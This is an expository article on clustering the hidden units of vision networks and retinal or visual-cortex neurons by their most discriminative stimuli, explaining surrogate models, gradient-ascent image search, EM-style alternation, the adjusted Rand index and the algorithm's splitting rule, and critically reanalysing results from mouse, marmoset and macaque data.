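# Clustering a vision network's hidden units by their most discriminative inputs

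## What is being clustered, and why

A vision network is a program that turns an image into numbers, such as the probability that the image shows a dog, by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of many small computing elements called units, and the layers between the image and the output are called hidden. Training sets the strengths of the connections between units, and nobody decides in advance what a given hidden unit will compute. Anyone who wants to know how the network works has to examine the units after training, and a single layer may have hundreds or many thousands of them. If the units fell into a few dozen types, a person could study the types instead.

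Neuroscientists have had this problem for much longer, and they have made progress with it in the retina. *Most Discriminative Stimuli for Functional Cell Type Clustering* (Burg, Zenkel and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure that sorts neurons by searching for the images that best tell groups of them apart. This raises the question of whether the same procedure could sort the hidden units of an artificial network.

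### Units, channels and tuning

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, most often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Suppose a unit has two neighbouring pixels as inputs, with weights of −1 for the left pixel and +1 for the right. If the left pixel has brightness 0.2 and the right one 0.9, the activation is 0.7. If the pixels are swapped, the sum is −0.7, which the rule replaces with zero. So this unit responds only where the image changes from dark to light, from left to right. A unit's tuning is the way its activation depends on the image. Units in deeper layers combine the activations of earlier ones, and their tuning is rarely this easy to describe.

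A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can change its activation, which here is two pixels. Receptive fields grow with depth. If every filter covers 3 × 3 values, a unit in the first layer depends on 9 pixels and a unit in the second on 25. Similarly, a neuron's receptive field is the region of the visual scene where a change in light alters its firing.

Most vision networks of this kind are convolutional, meaning they apply the same weights at every position in the image. All the units that share one set of weights form a channel, or feature map. VGG-19, an older image classifier, has 128 channels in one of its early layers. Each channel has units at 32 × 32 positions, so the layer has 131,072 units, but they perform only 128 different computations.

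### What a type is in the retina

Retinal ganglion cells carry the eye's entire output to the brain. Cells of one type compute the same function at different places in the image. *The functional diversity of retinal ganglion cells in the mouse* (Baden, Berens and colleagues, 2016) describes each type as tiling the retina, with its cells' receptive fields lying side by side to cover the whole image. *A presynaptic source drives differing levels of surround suppression* reports that the mouse retina sends out more than 40 distinct signals in this way.

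Gauthier, Field and colleagues measured the tiling directly in *Receptive Fields in Primate Retina Are Coordinated to Sample Visual Space* (2009). They laid patches of monkey retina on an array of 512 electrodes and mapped the receptive fields of hundreds of cells at once. One patch had 88 ON parasol cells, which respond when light increases. Neighbouring cells' receptive fields had ragged outlines that interlocked. Rotating every field about its own centre by as little as 15 degrees made the coverage significantly less even. The team saw no such coordination between cells of different types.

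Tiling offers a way to check a clustering without relying on how similar two responses look. Baden and colleagues measure it with a coverage factor, roughly the number of times a group's receptive fields cover the retina. A single type scores 1 if its fields do not overlap and about 2 if they overlap by 30%. A score far below 1 suggests that the clustering has split a type. One of their groups scored 7.7, which fits four types lumped together, each tuned to a different direction of motion.

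Cells of one type differ from each other. When Gauthier and colleagues replaced each receptive field with the average one, coverage got worse, so the variation between cells had improved coverage. One type can also represent more than one feature. Deny, Ferrari and colleagues (2017), in *Multiplexed computations in retinal ganglion cells of a single type*, recorded from a uniform population in the rat retina while an object moved. The responses of cells near the object tracked its position almost linearly, while those of distant cells hardly depended on its position. Cells of one type share the function from image to response, but their responses at any given moment can differ a great deal.

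A functional type is a group of cells or units that compute nearly the same function of the image, with a gap between that group and the others. Without the gap, the population is a continuum, and any border drawn through it is arbitrary. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) argues that the excitatory neurons of the mouse visual cortex form such a continuum.

### Why one film for all cells does not work

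Burg and colleagues explain that cells can't be sorted into types by showing them all the same film and grouping those whose responses rise and fall together, because their receptive fields lie in different places and a different part of the film falls on each. Suppose that two cells both fire when something dark appears in their receptive fields, and that a dark bird flies across the screen from left to right. One cell fires in the first second and the other in the third, so their recordings look unrelated although the cells compute the same thing. A cell of another type that sits next to the first one may produce a recording rather similar to the first cell's.

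One solution is a stimulus that is the same across the whole screen. Baden and colleagues recorded more than 11,000 cells while the screen brightened and dimmed at varying speeds and contrasts, a stimulus they call a "chirp". They also showed moving bars, colour changes and flickering noise. They needed this variety because one group, which probably corresponds to a known type with small receptive fields, responded poorly to full-field stimuli but reliably to the bars. This approach requires experimenters to know which stimuli to show. Burg and colleagues object that this favours the types people already know about, and in the visual cortex, where neurons can be selective for complicated spatial patterns, the right set is much less clear.

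### A model in place of the neurons

A surrogate model gets around the problem. It is a network that researchers train to predict the recorded responses of real neurons and then study in their place. Neuroscientists usually call it a digital twin. A common design separates the features that all neurons share from the details of each neuron, and an influential version comes from Klindt, Ecker and colleagues (2017), in *Neural system identification for large populations separating "what" and "where"*. Its core is a stack of convolutional layers that computes one set of features for the whole population. Its readout gives each neuron a mask, which marks where in the image the neuron's receptive field lies, and a list of weights on the core's features. The predicted response of neuron *n* is

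$$\hat r_n = \sum_{i,j,k} c_{ijk}\, m_{ijn}\, w_{kn}$$

where $c_{ijk}$ is the value of feature *k* at image position (*i*, *j*), $m_{ijn}$ is the neuron's mask at that position and $w_{kn}$ is its weight on the feature. Two neurons with the same weights and different masks compute the same thing in different places.

The split also reduces the amount of data needed, which matters because recording time is short. Ten neurons that compute the same function at ten known positions provide ten times as much data about that function as one neuron. Klindt and colleagues simulated identical neurons at unknown positions and found that fitting ten of them together took less than a quarter of the data that separate regressions needed for the same accuracy.

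Surrogates have since become much larger. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a core on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice and then froze it. For a new mouse, they fitted only the readout and two modules that account for gaze and behaviour. With less than 30 minutes of recording, this matched the accuracy that a model built from scratch reached with more than an hour. The readout weights the core's features at a single location, the neuron's receptive field. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* uses the same kind of readout for the endings of retinal cells in the midbrain.

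Since the model estimates where each receptive field lies, a researcher can centre any picture on every neuron in turn, which no experiment could do for thousands of cells recorded at once. The comparison then no longer depends on position and mostly reflects function. However, the responses are predictions. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes screening over a million images per neuron with a surrogate model, and lists the reliance on predicted responses first among its limitations. Its analyses include only neurons whose responses the model predicts well on unseen data.

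### Images that excite one cell

With a model in hand, a researcher can also look for the image that drives one neuron or unit hardest, its maximally exciting input (MEI). Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, set out the standard search, gradient ascent on pixels. It starts from a random image $x_0$. At each step the computer works out, for every pixel, how much a slight brightening would raise the activation *a*, and moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it:

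$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_t}$$

Here ε is the step size. The calculus is the same as in training, but the image changes instead of the weights. Without further constraints, the search often produces fine-grained noise that strongly excites the unit but doesn't resemble anything recognizable, so researchers usually add a constraint that favors smooth or natural-looking images.

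An image tuned to a surrogate may not excite the neuron itself. Walker, Sinz, Tolias and their co-workers tested this in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). They recorded over 2,000 neurons in the visual cortex of each of five mice, fitted a surrogate, and computed MEIs for 150 neurons per mouse. Over the following days, they showed the mice those images and recorded the same neurons. Of the 750 neurons, 569 responded more strongly to the MEI than to the best image from a simpler, linear model. The difference was statistically significant for 228 of them, while only 10 neurons responded significantly more strongly to the linear model's image. This is good evidence that images tuned to a surrogate also excite the real neurons, though the team had picked neurons that responded reliably and that the models predicted reasonably well.

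An MEI may not help tell cells apart, because the search for it ignores how the image affects other cells. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image that maximises a classifier's output unit for "hartebeest", an antelope, will probably excite the unit for "impala" too. The remedy is to maximise the target's activation relative to the rest of the layer. Burg and colleagues point out that this often cannot work for single neurons, because cells of the same type respond so similarly that no image will excite one and silence the others. The target therefore has to be a whole type, but nobody knows the types beforehand, so one search has to find both the images and the groups.

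### Finding groups and their descriptions together

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is an old statistical method for problems like this. Suppose a laboratory measures how long each of 200 cells takes to respond to a flash, and the delays form two humps, one near 50 milliseconds and one near 120. If the laboratory knew which cells belonged to which hump, it could find each hump's centre and width by averaging. If it knew the centres and widths, it could work out which hump each cell probably came from. It knows neither, so EM starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations.

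In the expectation step, the computer uses the current humps to calculate the probability that each cell belongs to each hump. If both humps are bell curves (Gaussians) with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds and equally many cells, a cell with a delay of 80 milliseconds belongs to the faster group with probability 0.71 and to the slower one with probability 0.29. In the maximisation step, the computer recalculates the centre, width and share of each hump, weighting each cell by those probabilities. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing noticeably, and no round can make the fit worse.

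The fitted curves can depend on the initial guess, and a user who asks for two humps will get two, even from data with only one. Baden and colleagues clustered their retinal recordings with a mixture of Gaussians, using many features per cell instead of one delay. Burg and colleagues keep the alternation but describe each group by its most discriminative stimulus, an optimised image, instead of a bell curve.

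### Measuring whether two clusterings agree

Because the result can depend on the starting point, people run such a procedure several times and compare the clusterings. The usual measure is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is based on how often two runs agree about whether a pair belongs together, regardless of how the clusters are named. Suppose one run groups cell A with B and C with D, while another keeps A with B but leaves C and D each alone. Both runs put A and B together and separate them from C and D, so they agree on five of the six pairs. The Rand index before adjustment is 5/6, or 0.83.

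Some of that agreement would arise by luck. If the cells were shuffled among clusters of the same sizes, the runs would agree on 3.67 of the six pairs on average, a score of 0.61. The ARI is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{0.83 - 0.61}{1 - 0.61} \approx 0.57$$

This example is from the documentation for *sklearn.metrics.adjusted_rand_score* in scikit-learn, a Python library for data analysis. Identical clusterings score 1 and random ones score about 0. The index can also be negative. If the second run had paired A with C and B with D, it would be −0.5.

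### The artificial case

Can the procedure sort artificial units at all? If so, do the clusters reflect properties of the units or of the tools used to find them?

An artificial network is in one respect easier to study, because anyone who has its weights can compute any unit's activation for any image exactly, without recording noise or a surrogate. Even so, there appears to be no published application of the procedure to an artificial network. The nearest precedent is a test that Klindt and colleagues ran on their surrogate. They took 250 units from each of four VGG-19 channels, treated the channels as cell types, added noise to the activations and fitted the model without giving it the units' positions or channels. Each unit's largest feature weight correctly identified its channel for all 1,000 units. But VGG-19 computes every unit in a channel with the same filter, so these groups were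 built into the network. The test did not address the harder question of whether different channels fall into types.

A surrogate model may miss a property that separates two types of unit, gradient ascent may stop at an unrepresentative image, and a clustering algorithm built to return separate groups will divide even a continuum into them. A high adjusted Rand index (ARI) between runs does not rule out any of these problems, since two runs using the same tools can split a continuum in the same place.

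## How the clustering algorithm works

The algorithm needs each unit's response to any stimulus centred on its receptive field. Burg and colleagues take these responses from a surrogate model; an artificial network can supply its own, and the steps are the same. A stimulus can be a still image or a short clip. The computer then works through these steps:

1. Assign every unit at random to one of a few starting clusters.
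2. For each cluster, optimise one stimulus that drives its units and leaves the other clusters quiet.
3. Move each unit to the cluster whose stimulus drives it most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no unit moves.
5. Try to split each cluster into smaller ones. Keep the new clusters if the average score across all clusters rises, and delete any cluster that has no units left.
6. Repeat step 5 until no split helps. Then optimise all the stimuli fully and reassign the units one last time.

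Burg and colleagues call step 2 the M-step and step 3 the E-step, after expectation-maximisation.

A random start works because random groups usually differ slightly in their mix of units. Suppose a layer has 50 units of type A and 50 of type B, and random assignment puts 27 A's and 23 B's in cluster 1 and the rest in cluster 2. If an image produces a response of 4 in each A and 0 in each B, the mean response is 2.16 in cluster 1 and 1.84 in cluster 2. The search for an image that favours cluster 1 will therefore tend towards the A pattern, and the search for cluster 2 towards the B pattern. Step 3 then assigns every A to cluster 1 and every B to cluster 2. Real populations take more rounds because they usually contain more types than there are starting clusters, and the types respond to some of the same images.

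Once the stimuli are final, step 3 alone can classify a new unit. Burg and colleagues use this as a check. In the mouse retina and in V4, an intermediate area of the monkey visual cortex, they optimise the stimuli on 80% of the neurons and report results for the other 20%.

### The objective

Step 2 needs a number that tells the computer how well a stimulus singles out its cluster. For cluster *c* and its stimulus $x_c$, Burg and colleagues use

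$$J_c = \log \frac{\exp(\bar r_c(x_c)/\tau)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(\bar r_k(x_c)/\tau)}$$

Here *K* is the number of clusters, $\bar r_k(x_c)$ is the mean response of the units in cluster *k* to the stimulus, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The algorithm changes the pixels by gradient ascent, as in the search for a maximally exciting input (MEI), but it increases $J_c$ instead of a single unit's activation.

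The score is 0 if all the clusters respond equally and negative if the target responds less than the others. It can't exceed log *K*, because the sum in the denominator always includes the target's own term. This limit is 1.10 for three clusters and 1.95 for seven.

With three clusters and a temperature of 1.6, the value that Burg and colleagues chose, a stimulus that produces mean responses of 4, 1 and 1 scores 0.83 for the first cluster. One that produces 6, 4 and 1 scores 0.81. An MEI search would select the second stimulus because it drives the first cluster 50% more strongly, but it scores lower here because it also drives the second cluster.

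The score depends only on the differences between the clusters' responses, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change it. The competing cluster with the strongest response affects the score most. If the responses are 6, 4 and 1, a small reduction in the second cluster's response raises the score 6.5 times as much as the same reduction in the third cluster's.

Suppressing the competitors usually reduces the target's response. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2018), in *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, tried something similar with individual recording sites in V4. They used a surrogate model to search for images that would drive one site while keeping the others at their response to random noise. For 21 of 62 sites, the search found no image that drove even the modelled target above its response to noise. Without the suppression requirement, it failed for only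 3. When they showed the images to the monkeys, 41 sites responded more strongly to an image from the unrestricted search than to any of 640 natural images, compared with 19 for the search with suppression. The comparison is a little unfair, since the unrestricted search produced five images per site and the other only one, but many single sites were evidently hard to isolate. The objective $J_c$ is less strict, since the other clusters only have to respond less than the target, and units of the same type no longer compete once they share a cluster.

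### Temperature

The temperature sets how large a difference between two responses has to be before it counts as large. It is on the same scale as the responses, so if every response doubled, the temperature would have to double to keep the scores the same. The two stimuli from the example score very differently at other temperatures:

| Temperature | Responses 4, 1, 1 | Responses 6, 4, 1 |
|---|---|---|
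| 0.1 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| 1.6 | 0.831 | 0.813 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.023 |

At a temperature of 0.1, both stimuli reach the ceiling. Even responses of 4, 3 and 3 would come within 0.0001 of it. Once the target is slightly ahead of every other cluster, suppressing the others further would barely raise the objective, so the search stops doing it. Before that point, the search mostly suppresses whichever other cluster responds most. Burg and colleagues say that low temperatures give poor clusterings because one cluster's response dominates the objective and the stimulus doesn't suppress the rest.

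At a temperature of 100, all the scores are close to zero, and the objective is roughly the target's response minus the average response of all the clusters, divided by the temperature. The less selective stimulus now scores higher, because a stronger target response can make up for a strong competitor. The slope is also very shallow. For responses of 4, 1 and 1, a small increase in the target's response improves the score about 22 times less than at a temperature of 1.6, so a search with a fixed step size and a limited number of steps barely moves. Burg and colleagues found that a broad range of temperatures between these extremes worked for the mouse retina, but that range applies to their response scale and would not carry over to a network whose activations run from 0 to 100.

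### Limits on the stimulus

The search could also raise its score by increasing the contrast. If doubling the contrast doubled every response, then 4, 1 and 1 would become 8, 2 and 2, and the score would rise from 0.83 to 1.05 even though the ratios between the responses stayed the same. Burg and colleagues therefore fix the stimulus's overall strength, measured by its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, where zero is average brightness). They also cap individual pixel values.

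For the mouse retina, each stimulus is a clip of 50 frames, with 18 × 16 pixels in ultraviolet and the same number in green. The search starts from random noise and takes ten steps of gradient ascent. After every step, the algorithm rescales each frame to a norm of 30 and clips pixel values to the range the projector could show. The objective uses the predicted response averaged over the last ten frames.

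These limits affect which stimuli the search can select. The brightest permitted value is 6.27, while the darkest is −0.91 in ultraviolet and −0.65 in green. Setting about 23 of a frame's 576 pixel values to full brightness is enough to reach the full norm of 30, but a frame that is as dark as possible everywhere reaches only 19. The search can therefore use stronger bright patterns than dark ones. This asymmetry comes from the projector and the choice of zero, not from the cells.

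The settings differ between datasets. For V4, the stimuli are grey images of 100 × 100 pixels with a norm of 35. The search runs for up to 666 steps, and the algorithm blurs the gradient slightly before each one to discourage pixel-sized noise. For the marmoset retina, the stimuli are clips of 39 frames, the search runs for up to 10,000 steps, and the algorithm scores only the last moment of the predicted response. Anyone applying the algorithm to an artificial network has to choose all these settings again.

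### Why it is only EM-style

Burg and colleagues' algorithm alternates between two steps, as expectation-maximisation (EM) does, but it lacks EM's guarantee that no round makes the fit worse. Neal and Hinton (1998) show in *A View of the EM Algorithm* that both steps of EM maximise the same function, so neither can lower it. The E-step maximises it over the probabilities of the hidden variables, such as cluster membership, and the M-step maximises it over the model's parameters.

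Here the two steps maximise different things. Step 2 raises $J_c$, while step 3 gives each unit the stimulus that it responds to most, whatever that does to the scores. A small example with two clusters and a temperature of 1.6 shows the conflict:

| Unit | Cluster at first | Response to stimulus 1 | Response to stimulus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| u | 1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| b | 2 | 0 | 8 |

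Unit u responds slightly more to stimulus 2, so step 3 moves it to cluster 2. Cluster 2 did not respond to stimulus 1 before the move, but afterwards its mean response is 2, which lowers the score of stimulus 1 from 0.61 to 0.44. The score of stimulus 2 hardly changes. Following the rule therefore lowers the average score from 0.64 to 0.56. The next round of optimisation may make up the loss by finding a better stimulus 1, but this is not guaranteed. Units could also keep moving back and forth between clusters, so that the loop never ends.

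Two changes could each restore the guarantee. First, step 2 could maximise the cluster's own response and ignore the other clusters. Both steps would then raise the same total, the sum of every unit's response to its own cluster's stimulus. But the method would no longer produce discriminative stimuli, which is its purpose. Second, step 3 could move a unit only if the average score rises, so unit u would stay where it is. This check would take little computation, because the algorithm already has every unit's response to every stimulus. Burg and colleagues test neither variant, so it is unclear whether their simpler rule worsens the results in practice.

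The procedure also has no likelihood. EM normally fits a statistical model that assigns a probability to the data, so a user can test whether eight clusters explain held-out data better than seven. Here, the objective $J_c$ measures how well stimuli separate groups, not the probability of any response. The algorithm also doesn't give the probability that a unit belongs to a cluster, so it places units u and b in cluster 2 without showing whether one assignment is more certain than the other.

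*Learning to cluster neuronal function* introduces DECEMber, an algorithm closer to true EM. It models each cluster as a *t*-distribution (a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails) in the space of the neurons' readout weights, with its own centre and spread. Each round updates the membership probabilities, centres and spreads as in EM. A further step adjusts the surrogate so that it predicts the recorded responses well and the neurons gather more tightly around the centres. This step follows a different objective, so only the clustering part of the procedure is pure EM.

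One weakness of DECEMber is that the user has to choose the number of clusters beforehand. Its objective must also keep the cluster centres from collapsing into one point. The team simulated 2,500 neurons in two clearly separate groups and gave them to an older method, Deep Embedding Clustering, which uses a fixed spread for every cluster. The two centres quickly collapsed into one point, where that method's loss is zero, its best possible value. Learning the spreads with EM prevented the collapse in that test. Burg and colleagues' objective does not reward such a collapse, because clusters that respond identically to every stimulus score 0.

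### Splitting clusters

Burg and colleagues let the number of clusters change during the run. To test a split, the algorithm takes one cluster, assigns its units at random to candidate sub-clusters and runs the usual alternation on those sub-clusters alone. It reassigns the units after every step of stimulus optimisation, while the stimuli are still mostly noise. Otherwise, all the units might end up in one sub-cluster with the old stimulus. After 50 such steps, the algorithm restarts the stimuli of all clusters, old and new, from random values, optimises them together and reassigns every unit. It keeps the sub-clusters if the mean of $J_c$ over all clusters has increased.

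Whether this rule stops at the right number depends on how it treats a cluster that should stay whole. The paper doesn't derive this, but the answer follows from the objective. Suppose there are *K* − 1 clusters and every stimulus drives its own cluster so much more than the others that each score is at the ceiling, log(*K* − 1). Now divide one cluster into two halves whose units compute nearly the same thing. The other *K* − 2 clusters rise to the new ceiling, log *K*. But a stimulus for one half drives the other half just as hard, which doubles the denominator, so each half scores only log *K* − log 2. The mean is

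$$\frac{(K-2)\log K + 2(\log K - \log 2)}{K} = \log K - \frac{2}{K}\log 2$$

Going from seven clusters to eight in this way lowers the mean from 1.946 to 1.906, so the rule correctly rejects the split. If the cluster had contained two types that a stimulus can separate, the mean would have risen to log 8, or 2.079, which would have favored the split. This comparison depends on the factor 1/*K* in the objective, because without it a true split would leave the mean at 0. The factor doesn't affect the search for a stimulus, since *K* is fixed during the search.

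However, a false split lowers the mean score only slightly. The drop is 0.040 in this example, and it shrinks with more clusters, to only 0.004 when going from 100 to 101. It is also smaller when the stimuli are less selective. The best mouse runs ended with a mean score of about 1.0, roughly half the ceiling. If seven clusters score 1.00 each and all the off-target responses are equal, a false split lowers the mean to 0.98.

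Differences of this size can easily come from the optimiser. Every test restarts the stimuli from random noise, and the search during splitting takes only ten steps for the marmoset retina and one for V4. A lucky restart could raise the mean by more than 0.02 and make a false split look like an improvement. The rule requires no minimum gain and no repeat of the test, and the algorithm attempts many splits. If each false split had a 5% chance of passing, and the attempts were independent, at least one would pass in 30% of rounds with seven clusters. An unlucky restart can also hide a real division. Anyone using the method on a large layer should probably repeat each test several times and require a gain larger than the spread between repeats.

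Units that respond identically to every stimulus all prefer the same one of the two new stimuli, so step 3 puts them back together in one sub-cluster and leaves the other empty. False splits are a risk for units that are almost alike, because a tiny preference for one stimulus is enough to separate them.

The average also gives a cluster of three units the same weight as one of 300, so a few unusual units can form their own cluster if some stimulus isolates them well. The algorithm deletes only empty clusters, and Burg and colleagues discard the very small ones by hand before reporting their mouse and V4 results.

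In V4, they also limit runs that start with five clusters to three rounds of splitting, and runs that start with ten to two rounds. Each round can at most double the number of clusters, so both kinds of run could reach 40. The final number may partly reflect the limit on rounds, although a run that ends well below 40 has rejected some splits or lost some clusters.

### Weak and strong units

Step 3 assigns every unit to a cluster, even if the unit fits none of them. A unit with responses of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to three stimuli joins the first cluster, just like a unit with responses of 9, 0 and 0. If a unit responds to none of the stimuli, its cluster depends on how the software breaks ties. Units that fit no cluster dilute the mean response of the one they join, and the final list of clusters doesn't show that they are there.

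Some of these units may have a clear function that the search can't capture. Certain retinal cells, for example, fire steadily and fall silent when a stimulus appears. The algorithm requires every stimulus to excite its cluster, so Burg and colleagues suggest that searching for the most suppressing stimulus might identify such cells better.

Units with very large responses cause a different problem, because the objective uses cluster means. In a cluster of ten units, nine might respond with 1 to vertical stripes and 0 to horizontal ones, while the tenth responds with 50 to horizontal stripes and 0 to vertical ones. The mean response is then 0.9 to vertical stripes and 5 to horizontal stripes, so the search will favour horizontal stripes and the stimulus will represent only one of the ten units.

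For the marmoset retina and V4, Burg and colleagues avoid this by standardising each neuron's predicted responses, subtracting the neuron's mean over the surrogate's training stimuli and dividing by its standard deviation. Bashivan and colleagues standardised their recordings in much the same way, using responses to a fixed set of 25 images. Standardising affects the clusters through step 2, where it changes each unit's influence on the mean. It doesn't directly affect step 3, because rescaling all of a unit's responses by the same positive factor doesn't change which stimulus it responds to most strongly.

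Standardising removes the effect of scale but gives a large advantage to units that respond rarely. If a unit responds with 1 to half of all images and 0 to the rest, its standardised response when active is also 1. A unit that responds with 1 to only one image in a hundred has a much smaller standard deviation, so its standardised response when active is about 10. In a layer that mixes both kinds, the units that respond rarely could determine what a cluster's stimulus looks like.

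### Two stimuli per cluster

One stimulus can't distinguish every type of cell. ON-OFF cells in the retina, for example, respond to both increases and decreases in light, but a brightening stimulus also excites pure ON cells, and a darkening one also excites pure OFF cells. Burg and colleagues therefore try a version with two stimuli per cluster. They multiply each neuron's responses to the two stimuli and use the product in place of the single response, both in the objective and when they reassign neurons.

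The product of a neuron's responses to two inputs is large only if the neuron responds to both. Suppose an ON cell responds with 8 to brightening and 0.5 to darkening, and an ON-OFF cell responds with 4 to each. Adding the responses gives 8.5 for the ON cell and 8 for the ON-OFF cell, which barely separates them. Multiplying the responses gives 4 and 16. In a trial on the mouse retina, one cluster acquired two clips with opposite time courses, and most of its cells were ON-OFF cells.

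Multiplying the two responses can cause problems outside that trial. The mouse surrogate predicts only positive responses, but standardised responses can be negative. Two responses of −2 have a product of 4, so a neuron that both stimuli suppress would look like one that both excite. Products are also on a different scale from single responses, so a temperature that suits one may be too low for the other. The objective also doesn't require the two stimuli to differ. Burg and colleagues suggest adding a term that rewards diversity and mention other ways to combine the responses, such as taking the smaller of the two. The minimum would still require a response to both stimuli and would avoid the problems with scale and negative values.

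## What the method found in the retina and visual cortex

Burg and colleagues ran the algorithm on recordings from retinal ganglion cells in mice and marmosets and from neurons in macaque area V4. The mouse retina is the strictest test because neuroscientists have already divided its cells into types. V4 has no established list of types to compare the clusters with.

| | Mouse retina | Marmoset retina | Macaque V4 |
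|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2,448 | 167 | 1,030 |
| Clusters reported | 7 | 4 | 12 |
| Agreement with repeat runs (ARI) | 0.67, median of 11 | 0.96, median of 9 | 0.53, one repeat |
| Other grouping available | 17 types from a classifier | 9 hand-adjusted groups | groups based on single-neuron images |

### Mouse retina

Retinal ganglion cells fall into broad ON, OFF and ON-OFF groups, depending on whether they respond to brightening, darkening or both. Some cells respond only briefly to a change, and others keep firing while the new brightness lasts. Baden and colleagues divided these groups into at least 32 functional types, and later studies matched many of those to cell shapes and patterns of gene activity.

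A classifier assigned the recorded cells to these types. *Nitric oxide modulates contrast suppression* describes such a classifier, which predicts a cell's type from the size of its cell body and its responses to the chirp and to moving bars. Burg and colleagues removed cells whose type was too uncertain, along with types with fewer than 50 cells, leaving 17 types. The classifier is right about 79% of the time on test data, so some mismatches between clusters and types will come from wrong labels.

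The size of the dataset is a little unclear. The paper gives it as 2,448 cells, with 20% used for testing, but the figures list 621 test cells, which is 25% of 2,448. The number 2,448 probably counts only the training cells, since 621 is 20% of the two numbers combined.

After the team discarded clusters with fewer than ten cells, the main run had seven clusters. Two contained almost all the OFF and ON-OFF cells, with OFF cells tending towards one and ON-OFF cells towards the other. Another contained many of the fast ON cells, and two more contained most of the slow ON cells. The clusters also differed in the flicker speed their cells responded to most strongly, the size of their receptive fields and their sensitivity to ultraviolet light.

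The team describes the fast ON types as the clearest match to a single cluster. That cluster contained 93% of the cells in two of the three types, but only 38% of those in the third. The third type is by far the largest, so the cluster contained about 84 of the 160 fast ON cells in the test set.

A small cluster of 16 test cells matched a single type much better. This type, called "ON contrast suppressed", responds strongly when one colour brightens and another dims in the centre of the receptive field. The usual test stimuli had not revealed this preference, and researchers discovered it only recently, using the same surrogate model as Burg and colleagues. The algorithm found it again without type labels, and it is plainly visible from the cluster's stimulus alone.

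The remaining cluster consisted mostly of "OFF suppressed 2" cells but included other ON and OFF cells. Cells labeled "OFF suppressed 1" or "OFF suppressed 2" make up 175 of the 621 test cells and appeared in most of the clusters. This may not be a mistake, since Baden and colleagues' coverage factors suggest that each label combines several real types, which a correct clustering would separate.

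Seven clusters for 17 types is still a coarse result, partly because the surrogate hardly captures the direction of motion, which defines several of the types.

### How stable the mouse clusters are

Burg and colleagues compared the main run with eleven others that began from different random stimuli, assignments and numbers of clusters. One of these started with 30 clusters instead of five but also ended with seven. Its adjusted Rand index (ARI) with the main run was 0.87. The median ARI was 0.67.

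The run with the median score ended with only six clusters. It grouped the OFF and ON-OFF cells together, although the distinction between them is one of the most basic in the retina. The main run's result is therefore somewhat better than a user can expect from a single attempt.

The paper doesn't give an ARI between clusters and type labels, but the appendix has enough detail to calculate one for this six-cluster run. Merging the 17 labels into six broad groups (OFF with ON-OFF, fast ON, slow ON, and each of the three suppressed types on its own) gives an ARI of 0.27, or 0.36 without the two troublesome OFF suppressed types. One cluster collected 105 of the 130 OFF and ON-OFF cells, but 47 of the 160 fast ON cells ended up in the main cluster of slow ON cells. The runs agree with each other much better than this one agrees with the known types, even when those types are merged into broad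 groups.

The temperature seems to matter less. The team ran the algorithm three times at each of 13 temperatures from 0.025 to 102.4. Between 0.8 and 12.8, the final score hardly changed, and the runs ended with five to seven clusters. Temperatures outside this range gave fewer clusters and lower scores. The team cautions that clustering algorithms generally find slightly too many or too few groups, and that finding the exact number of types requires a comparison with cell shapes or gene activity.

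The trial with two stimuli per cluster also ended with seven clusters. About 56 of the 94 ON-OFF cells fell into the cluster whose two clips had opposite time courses, compared with 5 of the 32 pure OFF cells, so the second stimulus helped separate the two groups.

Burg and colleagues describe the cluster as consisting mainly of ON-OFF types, but the numbers in the appendix do not support this. The 56 ON-OFF cells make up only 40% of the cluster's 140 test cells. Another 40 or so belong to a single fast ON type that prefers edges of a particular orientation. Those cells are probably in the cluster because the two clips also contained oriented patterns.

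### Marmoset retina

The marmoset recordings come from a single retina, where an electrode array measured 167 cells during a greyscale film. The algorithm found four clusters, which Burg and colleagues call fast OFF, slow OFF, slow ON and fast ON. They think the fast clusters are probably parasol cells and the slow ones midget cells, another well-known type in primates.

For comparison, they used an existing grouping based on each cell's spike-triggered average, which is the average of the flickering noise just before the cell fired. This average shows roughly what pattern of light the cell responds to. Researchers started with its time course and the size of the receptive field, then adjusted the groups by hand until the cells in each had similar sizes and tiled the retina. This produced nine groups, which the team does not regard as ground truth.

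The paper's table shows very little agreement between the two groupings, although the paper reports "overall good agreement". The row percentages imply that the fast OFF cluster contains 153 of the 167 cells. These include 82 of the 86 cells in the largest of the nine groups, all 45 in the second largest, and most cells from the smaller groups.

The printed label for the cluster is 135, almost certainly a misprint for 153. The labels for the other three clusters are 7, 4 and 3, which match the percentages, and only 153 brings the total to 167. With these counts, the ARI between the two groupings is 0.09, barely better than chance.

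The high agreement between runs is therefore less impressive than it looks, because one cluster contains 92% of the cells and the runs mostly agree about which 14 cells to leave out of it. Moving one cell from the slow OFF cluster to the large one would lower the ARI from 1 to 0.96, so the median repeat may have differed from the main run by only about one cell. The algorithm reliably finds the same division, but that division leaves most of the cells in one unsorted group.

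It also makes the proposed cell types doubtful. If the fast OFF cells were all parasol cells and the slow OFF cells all midget cells, the sample would have 153 of one and 7 of the other. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* describes a marmoset retina recording with 78 cells that resembled OFF midget cells and 40 that resembled OFF parasol cells. The large cluster more likely contains both types.

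On that recording, DECEMber, the algorithm that clusters a surrogate's readout weights, separated the OFF midget cells from the OFF parasol cells almost perfectly, and even picked out a group of only five ON cells. It had an advantage, because the user has to tell it how many clusters to look for. Still, a surrogate model of a marmoset retina can evidently contain the information needed to tell these types apart. This suggests that the distinction was lost in the search for stimuli or the splitting rule, though the comparison isn't conclusive because the two studies used different models.

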